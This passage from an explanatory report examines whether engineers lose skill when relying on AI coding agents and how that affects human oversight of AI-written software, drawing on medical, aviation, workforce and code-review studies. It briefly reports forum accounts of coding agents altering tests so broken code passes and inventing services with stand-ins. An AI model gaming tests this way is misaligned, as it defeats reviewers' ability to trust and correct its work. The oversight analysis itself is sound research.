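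The mix of patients may also have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but other differences between the patients may explain part of it. The rate also fell most at the centers where it had been highest, which would be expected if luck had raised their earlier results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

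Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In three months they could hardly have forgotten what an adenoma looks like, especially while they were still doing almost half of their examinations unaided. They may instead have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it.

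A newer study supports this explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after its removal. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
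|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from those at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their decline may disappear once the AI is gone for good. But the AI never improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may have relied on it too little to get worse without it.

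The difference between relying on a tool and forgetting a skill also matters in code review. One engineer may skim an agent's code because an AI reviewer will check it later, while another may no longer be able to follow the code. Both might do equally poorly on a single test of their ordinary work, but only the first could do better just by reading more carefully.

### Pilots without the flight computer

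Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than software engineers, and they too now supervise a system that does most of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average.

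The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the system that shows them how to steer turned off. Yet when they approached the airport area with both off, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in five of 48 cases, compared with one of 48 on autopilot. That difference could be due to chance.

The pilots had more trouble when they had to do the thinking that the flight computer normally does, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding on the next step of the route, and noticing that an instrument had failed. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work." All 16 pilots had once learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none had practiced it recently. When they navigated this way, they missed the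 assigned altitude in five of 32 cases, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. When they flew by hand along a route stored in the computer, their misses averaged less than 1,000 feet.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or steering guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse at the thinking tasks. Perhaps paying attention to the automation keeps these skills in practice, although pilots with better skills may also find it easier to pay attention.

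Nobody had tested these pilots when they first learned the older methods, so the study can't show how much they had lost. A 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, did measure skills at the start. The researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills lasted, but they became significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of a flight.

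Programming consists almost entirely of the kind of thinking that faded in pilots. Following a program's data from one function to the next is much like keeping track of a plane without a map. Recalling how to write a loop is a mental procedure, even though engineers type the result. The studies of pilots therefore give some reason to expect engineers to lose both skills if they stop practicing them.

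But an engineer who directs agents doesn't necessarily stop practicing. Engineers practice reading code when they go through an agent's work line by line, and they practice debugging when they work out why its fix failed. An engineer who accepts changes because the tests pass gets neither kind of practice. If attention matters as much for engineers as it seems to for pilots, two people with the same training and the same agent could keep very different amounts of skill. Engineers also have more time to recover. A pilot who has lost track of the plane may have only seconds, while an engineer can usually stop, look something up and try again.

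The closest parallel in length of use may be a 2018 study of accountants by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the accountants had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade and, when their company took it away, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. No engineer has used coding agents for nearly that long.

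### What programmers report

Some experienced programmers say they have already lost skill. In *Stack Underflow*, Jarett Malouf (2026) describes taking a coding test after more than a decade of programming. Malouf, who works at a large technology company and hands much of the job to an agent, understood the problem and could have taught someone the solution, but got stuck writing the code and gave up. Malouf was shocked at no longer being able to build a tree (a common way of organizing data) in Java.

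Malouf's knowledge of how software fits together seemed intact. Since directing an agent depends more on that knowledge than on writing Java from memory, the loss may have done little harm to Malouf's work, just as forgetting TypeScript did little harm to Cherny's. Both accounts are about writing code. It would be more worrying if an engineer no longer noticed duplicated rules or unsafe exports in other people's code, but that engineer might never report the loss, because people don't usually know what they have missed.

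Surveys show that engineers are practicing less. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI assistants, first in October 2024 and again six months later, and 95 answered both times. 82% of participants said they spent less time writing code. Most also reported spending less time on the survey's other development tasks, though the balance of their work shifted somewhat from creating code toward checking it. Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the time saved goes into the new work of directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it.

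This is the only study here that follows the same professional engineers over time, but it surveyed their views of their work rather than testing them. The engineers also answered questions about how AI had affected their skills, but the paper doesn't report the answers. Those answers would be hard to interpret anyway, since developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI was saving them time. The survey ended in April 2025, before most engineers had started using agents.

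Other sources make the evidence for atrophy in programming sound stronger than it is. The subheading of Lenharo's article says that studies show AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers", but its evidence on engineers is Shen and Tamkin's experiment. *Vibe Coding* counts at least three empirical studies on skill atrophy and quotes Anthropic's account of the same experiment. Participants who used AI in that experiment learned less about a library that was new to them, but nobody lost a skill they already had.

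Nobody has measured skill atrophy in experienced engineers. To do so, researchers would have to test the same engineers without AI before and after a long period of using agents, using different code of equal difficulty each time. They would also need a group that kept coding by hand, because scores could also drop because of age, a change of job or lack of interest in the test. Such a group would be hard to find in late 2026. Keeping people away from AI can be difficult even for an hour. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot runs, between a quarter and a third of the people who had agreed to work without AI used it anyway.

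The test should also separate writing code from reading and debugging it. If engineers like Malouf have lost only the ability to write code, pre-LLM engineers could keep most of their advantage in directing agents. If they are also getting worse at finding faults, their advantage is shrinking, and they and their employers may not have noticed.

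## What this means for human oversight of AI-written software

Oversight is people's ability to notice, understand and correct what an AI system does wrong. Nearly all of today's senior engineers, who do much of this work for software, learned to program before LLMs. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar situation among the people who monitored automated plants.

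### The operators who used to run the plant by hand

Designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but they can't automate everything. The operators keep the remaining tasks, which usually include watching the machinery and taking over when it fails. Handling a failure takes more skill than an ordinary shift did before automation, and the operators have had less practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, but after years of only watching, they may overshoot in both directions as a beginner does.

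Operators also get worse at working out what has gone wrong. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through use and feedback. People who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises won't understand or remember much. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

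Applied to software, the argument has four premises:

1. People must catch what agents get wrong.
2. Catching it takes skill.
3. People gain and keep that skill by programming without AI.
4. They are doing less and less of that.

If all four are true, oversight will get worse as pre-LLM engineers retire or fall out of practice. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) quotes a forum commenter who called this problem a "Catch-22" and asked where new experienced engineers will come from if only experienced engineers can use AI well and people become experienced by working without it. Alasdair Allan calls this the "supervision paradox" in the conference talk *The Ladder is Missing Rungs* (2026).

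### Does the argument hold for software?

People currently have to catch agents' mistakes because tests and automated reviewers miss many of them, but it is less clear that people will always have to. Bainbridge pointed out that a company automates a job because the machine does it better, then asks a person to check that the machine is doing it well. A computer can make a fully specified decision faster than any person can check it, and can take more factors into account, so the person can judge only whether the result is acceptable.

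That limited kind of judgment will matter even if agents stop making programming errors. An engineer who can't follow 10,000 lines of new code can still ask whether a departing salesperson should be able to download the client list. Software companies don't have to catch every mistake before release because they can undo many of them later, but they can't take back a client list once a competitor has it.

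There is good evidence that people need knowledge to catch mistakes, but not that they always need programming knowledge. Anthropic found that in the Claude Code sessions, people outside software succeeded nearly as often as software workers, while people who knew little about the task did much worse. A person who knows the business may still miss a security hole.

The weakest premise is that engineers have to learn the skill by programming without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI users who asked the assistant about concepts or about the code it had written scored about as well as people who worked without AI. Bainbridge argues that skill requires use and feedback, which people can also get while supervising a machine. She wrote that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it. An engineer whose agent fails several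 times a day is in a similar position if they work out why it failed.

As agents improve, engineers will get less of this practice. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which people rarely have to correct, may need the greatest investment in training. Someone who learned to supervise the unreliable agents of 2025 may therefore have had better practice than someone who starts in 2030 with agents that seldom fail. If so, the relevant cutoff for oversight may be when agents became reliable rather than when ChatGPT came out.

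Engineers are writing less code by hand, but it is less clear whether they are also reading and debugging less, because directing an agent can involve a lot of both.

### How Anthropic's engineers describe the problem

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their work with Claude and interviewed 53 of them. Its report, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it too much. One employee worried more about being unable to use AI safely for important work than about being unable to do the work alone.

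In the interviews, engineers described using these skills. A security engineer rejected a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior might suggest. A senior engineer mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, and credited this knowledge to having learned software engineering "the hard way". The same engineer thought that earlier in their career, they would have needed a lot of deliberate effort to keep learning instead of accepting whatever the model produced.

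Another employee explained that people learn less about a system when Claude takes them straight to a fault. An engineer who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads documentation and code that turn out to be unrelated to it, and this reading gives the engineer a picture of how the whole system works.

Others weren't worried. One said their skills were definitely fading but could come back if needed. Another objected that talk of "getting rusty" assumes coding will someday return to how it used to be. These replies are reasonable if engineers need the skills only to write code, but they don't address the worry about supervision. An engineer also needs the skills to recognize a bad change, and may not realize when it's time to relearn them.

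More than half of the people surveyed said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude. But when Anthropic compared internal Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025, it found that people were stepping in less often. The longest run of actions Claude took without human input grew from about 10 to 21 on average, and the average number of messages a person sent per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Claude may have needed less correction by August, but its supervisors also had fewer chances to practice correcting it.

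Some employees thought junior engineers were getting less help from senior ones. One person said 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that juniors asked fewer questions, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their teams worked together.

All of this is opinion from employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude. The survey wasn't anonymous, people with strong views were probably more likely to reply, and Anthropic didn't test anyone's skills. The models the employees used were also far weaker than today's. The interviews show that some engineers who were unusually well placed to notice the problem took it seriously, but not that their supervision had become worse.

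### More changes than anyone can read

Even excellent reviewers catch faults only in the changes they read. Suppose a company's agents produce 500 changes a week, of which 25 are faulty. Its reviewers have time to read 100, chosen at random, so they see an average of five faulty changes. If they catch 60% of those rather than 30%, they stop an average of three a week instead of 1.5, but more than 20 still get through.

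| What the company reviews | Faults stopped by reviewers who catch 60% | Faults stopped by reviewers who catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 changes at random | 3 | 1.5 |
| 200 changes at random | 6 | 3 |
| The 100 riskiest, if they include 15 of the faults | 9 | 4.5 |

In this example, doubling the time for review would stop as many faults as doubling the reviewers' skill. A company that worries only about losing its veterans may overlook the larger problem, which is that most changes go unreviewed. Even perfect reviewers would stop only five of the 25 faults if they read 100 changes at random.

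The company could have its reviewers skim all 500 changes instead, giving each one a fifth of the time. The better reviewers would then need to catch at least 12% of the faults to stop as many as before. They might manage that if most faults are obvious, but subtle ones, such as a second copy of a permission rule, are easy to miss when skimming.

Some teams already describe this kind of overload. Baltes and colleagues analyzed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, mostly from 2025, and found a team of six reviewers that received 30 pull requests a day. At five each, reviewing could easily take up most of their time. One reviewer complained of feeling like the first human to look at the code. The posts overrepresent people who were annoyed, because the researchers searched for the phrase "AI slop". But *Vibe Coding* also cites team records in which time spent on code review rose by 441%.

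Reviewers may also stop paying attention before they run out of time. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Reading code is more active than watching a dial, but in the example above a reviewer sees 19 good changes for every bad one. Plants sometimes made operators write a log to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can similarly click "approve" without noticing what a change does.

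### What automated checks still need from people

*Automated review* can cover every change. In Shen and colleagues' test on difficult fixes, the strongest Claude model rejected 55% of the wrong fixes at its highest effort, and the models as a group rejected about 9% of the correct ones. At those rates, an automated reviewer would stop about 14 of the company's 25 faulty changes, compared with three for good human reviewers. It would also wrongly flag about 43 good changes. A person or another agent would then have to decide which of the 57 warnings were right, and checking them all by hand would take more than half of the reviewers' time.

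A company also has to know how often its automated reviewer is wrong. Bainbridge similarly pointed out that a plant that relies on an alarm to detect faults needs a way to find out when the alarm isn't working. A company can insert faults into a few changes and count how many the reviewer catches, but people have to choose faults that resemble the ones they fear. If they don't know a fuel-reserve rule, they won't think to test whether the reviewer catches violations of it.

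In extreme cases, automated review can also be expensive. *Vibe Coding* describes three developers who ran about a hundred agents to review every pull request, problem report and saved change in one project. Their bill for 30 days came to $1.3 million.

Tests are much easier to run on every change, and they are especially good at catching old faults that come back. People still have to decide which results are right and make sure the tests check for them. In the posts that Baltes and colleagues collected, developers described agents that changed tests so that broken code would pass. One agent made up outside services and then wrote stand-ins for them. The code could work perfectly with the stand-ins and still fail in real use.

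Djinnlang relies on formal proof, which can cover every possible input, but somebody still has to get the specification right. If the rule for the export mistakenly let temporary staff see the largest clients, the proof would be correct and the export would still leak the list.

*Reviewing only risky changes* uses people's time better. In the example, choosing those changes well triples the number of faults each group stops, so the difference between the groups also triples, from 1.5 faults to 4.5. Skilled reviewers therefore become more valuable once a company knows which changes to give them.

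Choosing which changes to review requires someone who can recognize risk. Changes to payments or passwords are obvious candidates. Lengthening the time limit on a link looks harmless, but a password reset link that works for a year would be dangerous. The company also needs to read some of the changes it considers safe, because otherwise it won't find out whether its idea of risk is wrong.

A company can limit the damage from faults that nobody catches. For example, it can release a change to 1% of customers and withdraw it automatically if errors increase. This works well for crashes, but not for an export that includes deleted clients, because the system records no error.

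### Did Amazon require senior approval?

Companies might also respond by having senior engineers approve what juniors do with AI. In March 2026, news outlets reported that Amazon had introduced such a rule, but Amazon denies it.

On March 10, Amazon's retail technology staff met to discuss a week of failures on its shopping site. In one outage, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, cites a Financial Times report on an internal email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge. Junior and mid-level engineers would reportedly need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

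Amazon calls the reports of new approval requirements false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the mistake spread further than Amazon's systems should have allowed. Amazon also notes that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

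Other reporting complicates the company's account but does not confirm the rule. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that a document prepared for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell acknowledged safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. That friction would be an example of checking risky changes more carefully, whoever makes them.

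After a separate incident in its cloud business, Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to live systems. A peer doesn't have to be senior, so it would be wrong to cite Amazon as a company known to require senior approval of AI-assisted code.

Such a rule might not have prevented the wiki mistake. Catching it required knowing that the page was out of date, and a junior who had worked on that system the previous month would be more likely to know this than a senior from another team. If the engineer acted on the advice without submitting a code change, there may have been nothing for a senior to approve.

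A seniority rule would also make the shortage of reviewers worse. If junior and mid-level engineers submit 400 changes a week and seniors have time to review 100, either 300 changes have to wait or each of the 400 gets a quarter of the usual review time. The rule also assumes that seniors catch more faults, and the evidence for that is still limited.

Review by senior engineers might do more good as training. Juniors could learn a lot from it if seniors have time to explain why they reject a change. But if only seniors may approve changes, juniors get little practice at deciding for themselves.

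Some organizations hold whoever submits the code responsible for it. Baltes and colleagues quote one policy that forbids engineers to shift responsibility for a pull request to AI. *Vibe Coding* reports that two open-source projects also have rules on AI use: the Linux kernel project requires contributors to label AI-assisted work, and the Rust project bans "vibecoded" contributions. These rules apply equally to veterans and newcomers, but they make code safer only if the person responsible can tell when something is wrong with it.

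### Who will replace today's reviewers?

Companies that hire fewer junior engineers will have fewer to promote later. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP payroll records to follow employment at a fixed set of US firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

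The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. This matters for oversight because the people who weren't hired would have started learning the job. If a fifth fewer people enter software each year, then a decade later there will be about a fifth fewer engineers with ten years' experience, other things being equal.

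But the 19% figure covers all exposed occupations, including customer service. The gap remains when the researchers leave out computer occupations, so software developers can't fully explain it, and their own gap could be larger or smaller. *Canaries in the AI-First Workplace*, a newsletter by Yesha Sivan, cites the 2025 version of the study for a 20% fall in the employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 between October 2022 and July 2025. That figure has no comparison group, so it also reflects any other causes of weak hiring in software.

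Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that AI caused the gap, and they examined several other explanations:

| Other explanation | Evidence against it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates made firms hire less | The gap kept widening long after rates peaked | Rates still affect hiring overall |
| Firms were undoing pandemic hiring | By November 2022, exposed jobs were already back near their earlier relative position | Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT |
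| Remote work or trouble in the technology industry | The gap remains after accounting for remote work and leaving out technology firms | Other industry changes may matter |
| Exposed jobs employ more educated people | None that settles it | The gap shrinks after adjusting for education |

The result for education is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates' prospects in general. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education would hide part of its effect. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), an earlier reply to critics by the same researchers, argues that interest rates poorly explain a decline concentrated among entry-level workers.

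The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The firms in the sample tend to be large, and AI-exposed occupations are overrepresented. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Fewer young people are probably starting out in exposed jobs, but it is still unclear how much of this is due to AI.

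The study also distinguishes between codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and mentoring. Young workers' employment fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Employers may therefore consider experience harder to replace, but this finding doesn't show how more people would gain it if employers stopped hiring beginners.

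### Fewer students in computing

The supply of future engineers is shrinking at universities too. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrollment data from US colleges, reported that enrollment in computer and information science programs fell at every level and type of institution in fall 2025, by between 3.6% and 14.0%. Graduate programs had the largest decline, while total enrollment grew by 1.0%. Its *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights* reported that in spring 2026, four-year institutions had 8.4% fewer computing undergraduates than a year earlier, and two-year institutions had 11.2% fewer.

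AI is one likely reason, because students can see that entry-level jobs are harder to get, but fewer international students are also coming. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a Clearinghouse researcher attributed the fall 2025 decline to both causes. US policies had disrupted student visas, and the overall drop in graduate enrollment was mostly in master's programs, where the number of international students had been growing quickly.

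The National Student Clearinghouse found in its fall 2025 data that students were moving toward applied, data-focused and health programs rather than leaving science and technology. A health data graduate may know less about security than a computer science graduate but more about how a wrong diagnosis code affects a patient's bill, and so might be better at supervising hospital software.

Most students who started a four-year degree in fall 2025 will graduate around 2029, so the drop in enrollment can't explain the current shortage of review time. It might not cause a shortage later if automated reviewers improve enough, or if the students who stay away would not have become good engineers. Enrollment figures also don't measure how much computing students learn.

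### Training people to supervise agents

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Some operators evidently wanted this, since she knew of one automated plant where the night shift switched to manual control unless managers were present. A few of the engineers Anthropic interviewed similarly solve a problem themselves occasionally, even when they know Claude could do it.

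Where manual control is impractical, Bainbridge suggested using a simulator. Software companies can build one cheaply by restoring an old version of their product with a known fault and asking a trainee to find it. They could also plant faults in an agent's change for trainees to find. But a simulator can't prepare trainees for kinds of faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, and she considered it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to supply the intelligence.

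Teams could also review prompts together with code. Senior engineers in Feng and colleagues' study did this, which let one of them notice a junior's "prompting spiral" that the finished code alone might not have revealed. Developers in Baltes and colleagues' study proposed related measures, such as walking through a change together, requiring authors to review their own work first, and refusing to review pull requests longer than 500 lines. InfoQ's *How to Develop Software Engineering Skills in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise recommends that seniors coach juniors and that people slow down to understand how their systems work. These ideas are sensible, but they take time from seniors who already have too much to review, and it isn't known how much they improve juniors' ability to catch agents' mistakes.

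Software could do some of the teaching. SHIELD, a prototype by Mehra and colleagues, runs alongside a coding agent. The agent records its reasons for each change, the alternatives it considered and how confident it was. SHIELD compares the ideas in that record with a map of what the engineer already knows. If it detects a gap, it queues a question for the engineer to answer when convenient. If the answer is poor, SHIELD gives a short lesson and then asks another question to check whether the lesson worked.

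In the payment example, SHIELD would ask the engineer why the agent had made each retry wait longer than the last. An engineer who already understood this wouldn't get the lesson. SHIELD is designed to avoid interrupting people or asking so many questions that they start ignoring all of them.

The design has some weaknesses. Busy engineers may never open the queue. SHIELD can build its first map of an engineer's knowledge from code the engineer wrote without AI, but the newcomers who need the most help may have written very little such code. SHIELD also relies on the coding agent's account of its own reasons, and if that account is wrong, the engineer may learn the mistake.

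So far, Mehra and colleagues report only promising feedback on SHIELD from demonstrations inside Accenture, and they plan user studies. There is better evidence for teaching people to write requirements. Ma and colleagues' randomized experiment found that it led to a clear improvement, but the experiment tested how well people instruct a model, not how well they catch its mistakes. To find out whether SHIELD improves oversight, a company could give it to a randomly chosen half of its new engineers. Six months later, the company could switch the tool off and have both groups review the same changes with the same planted faults.
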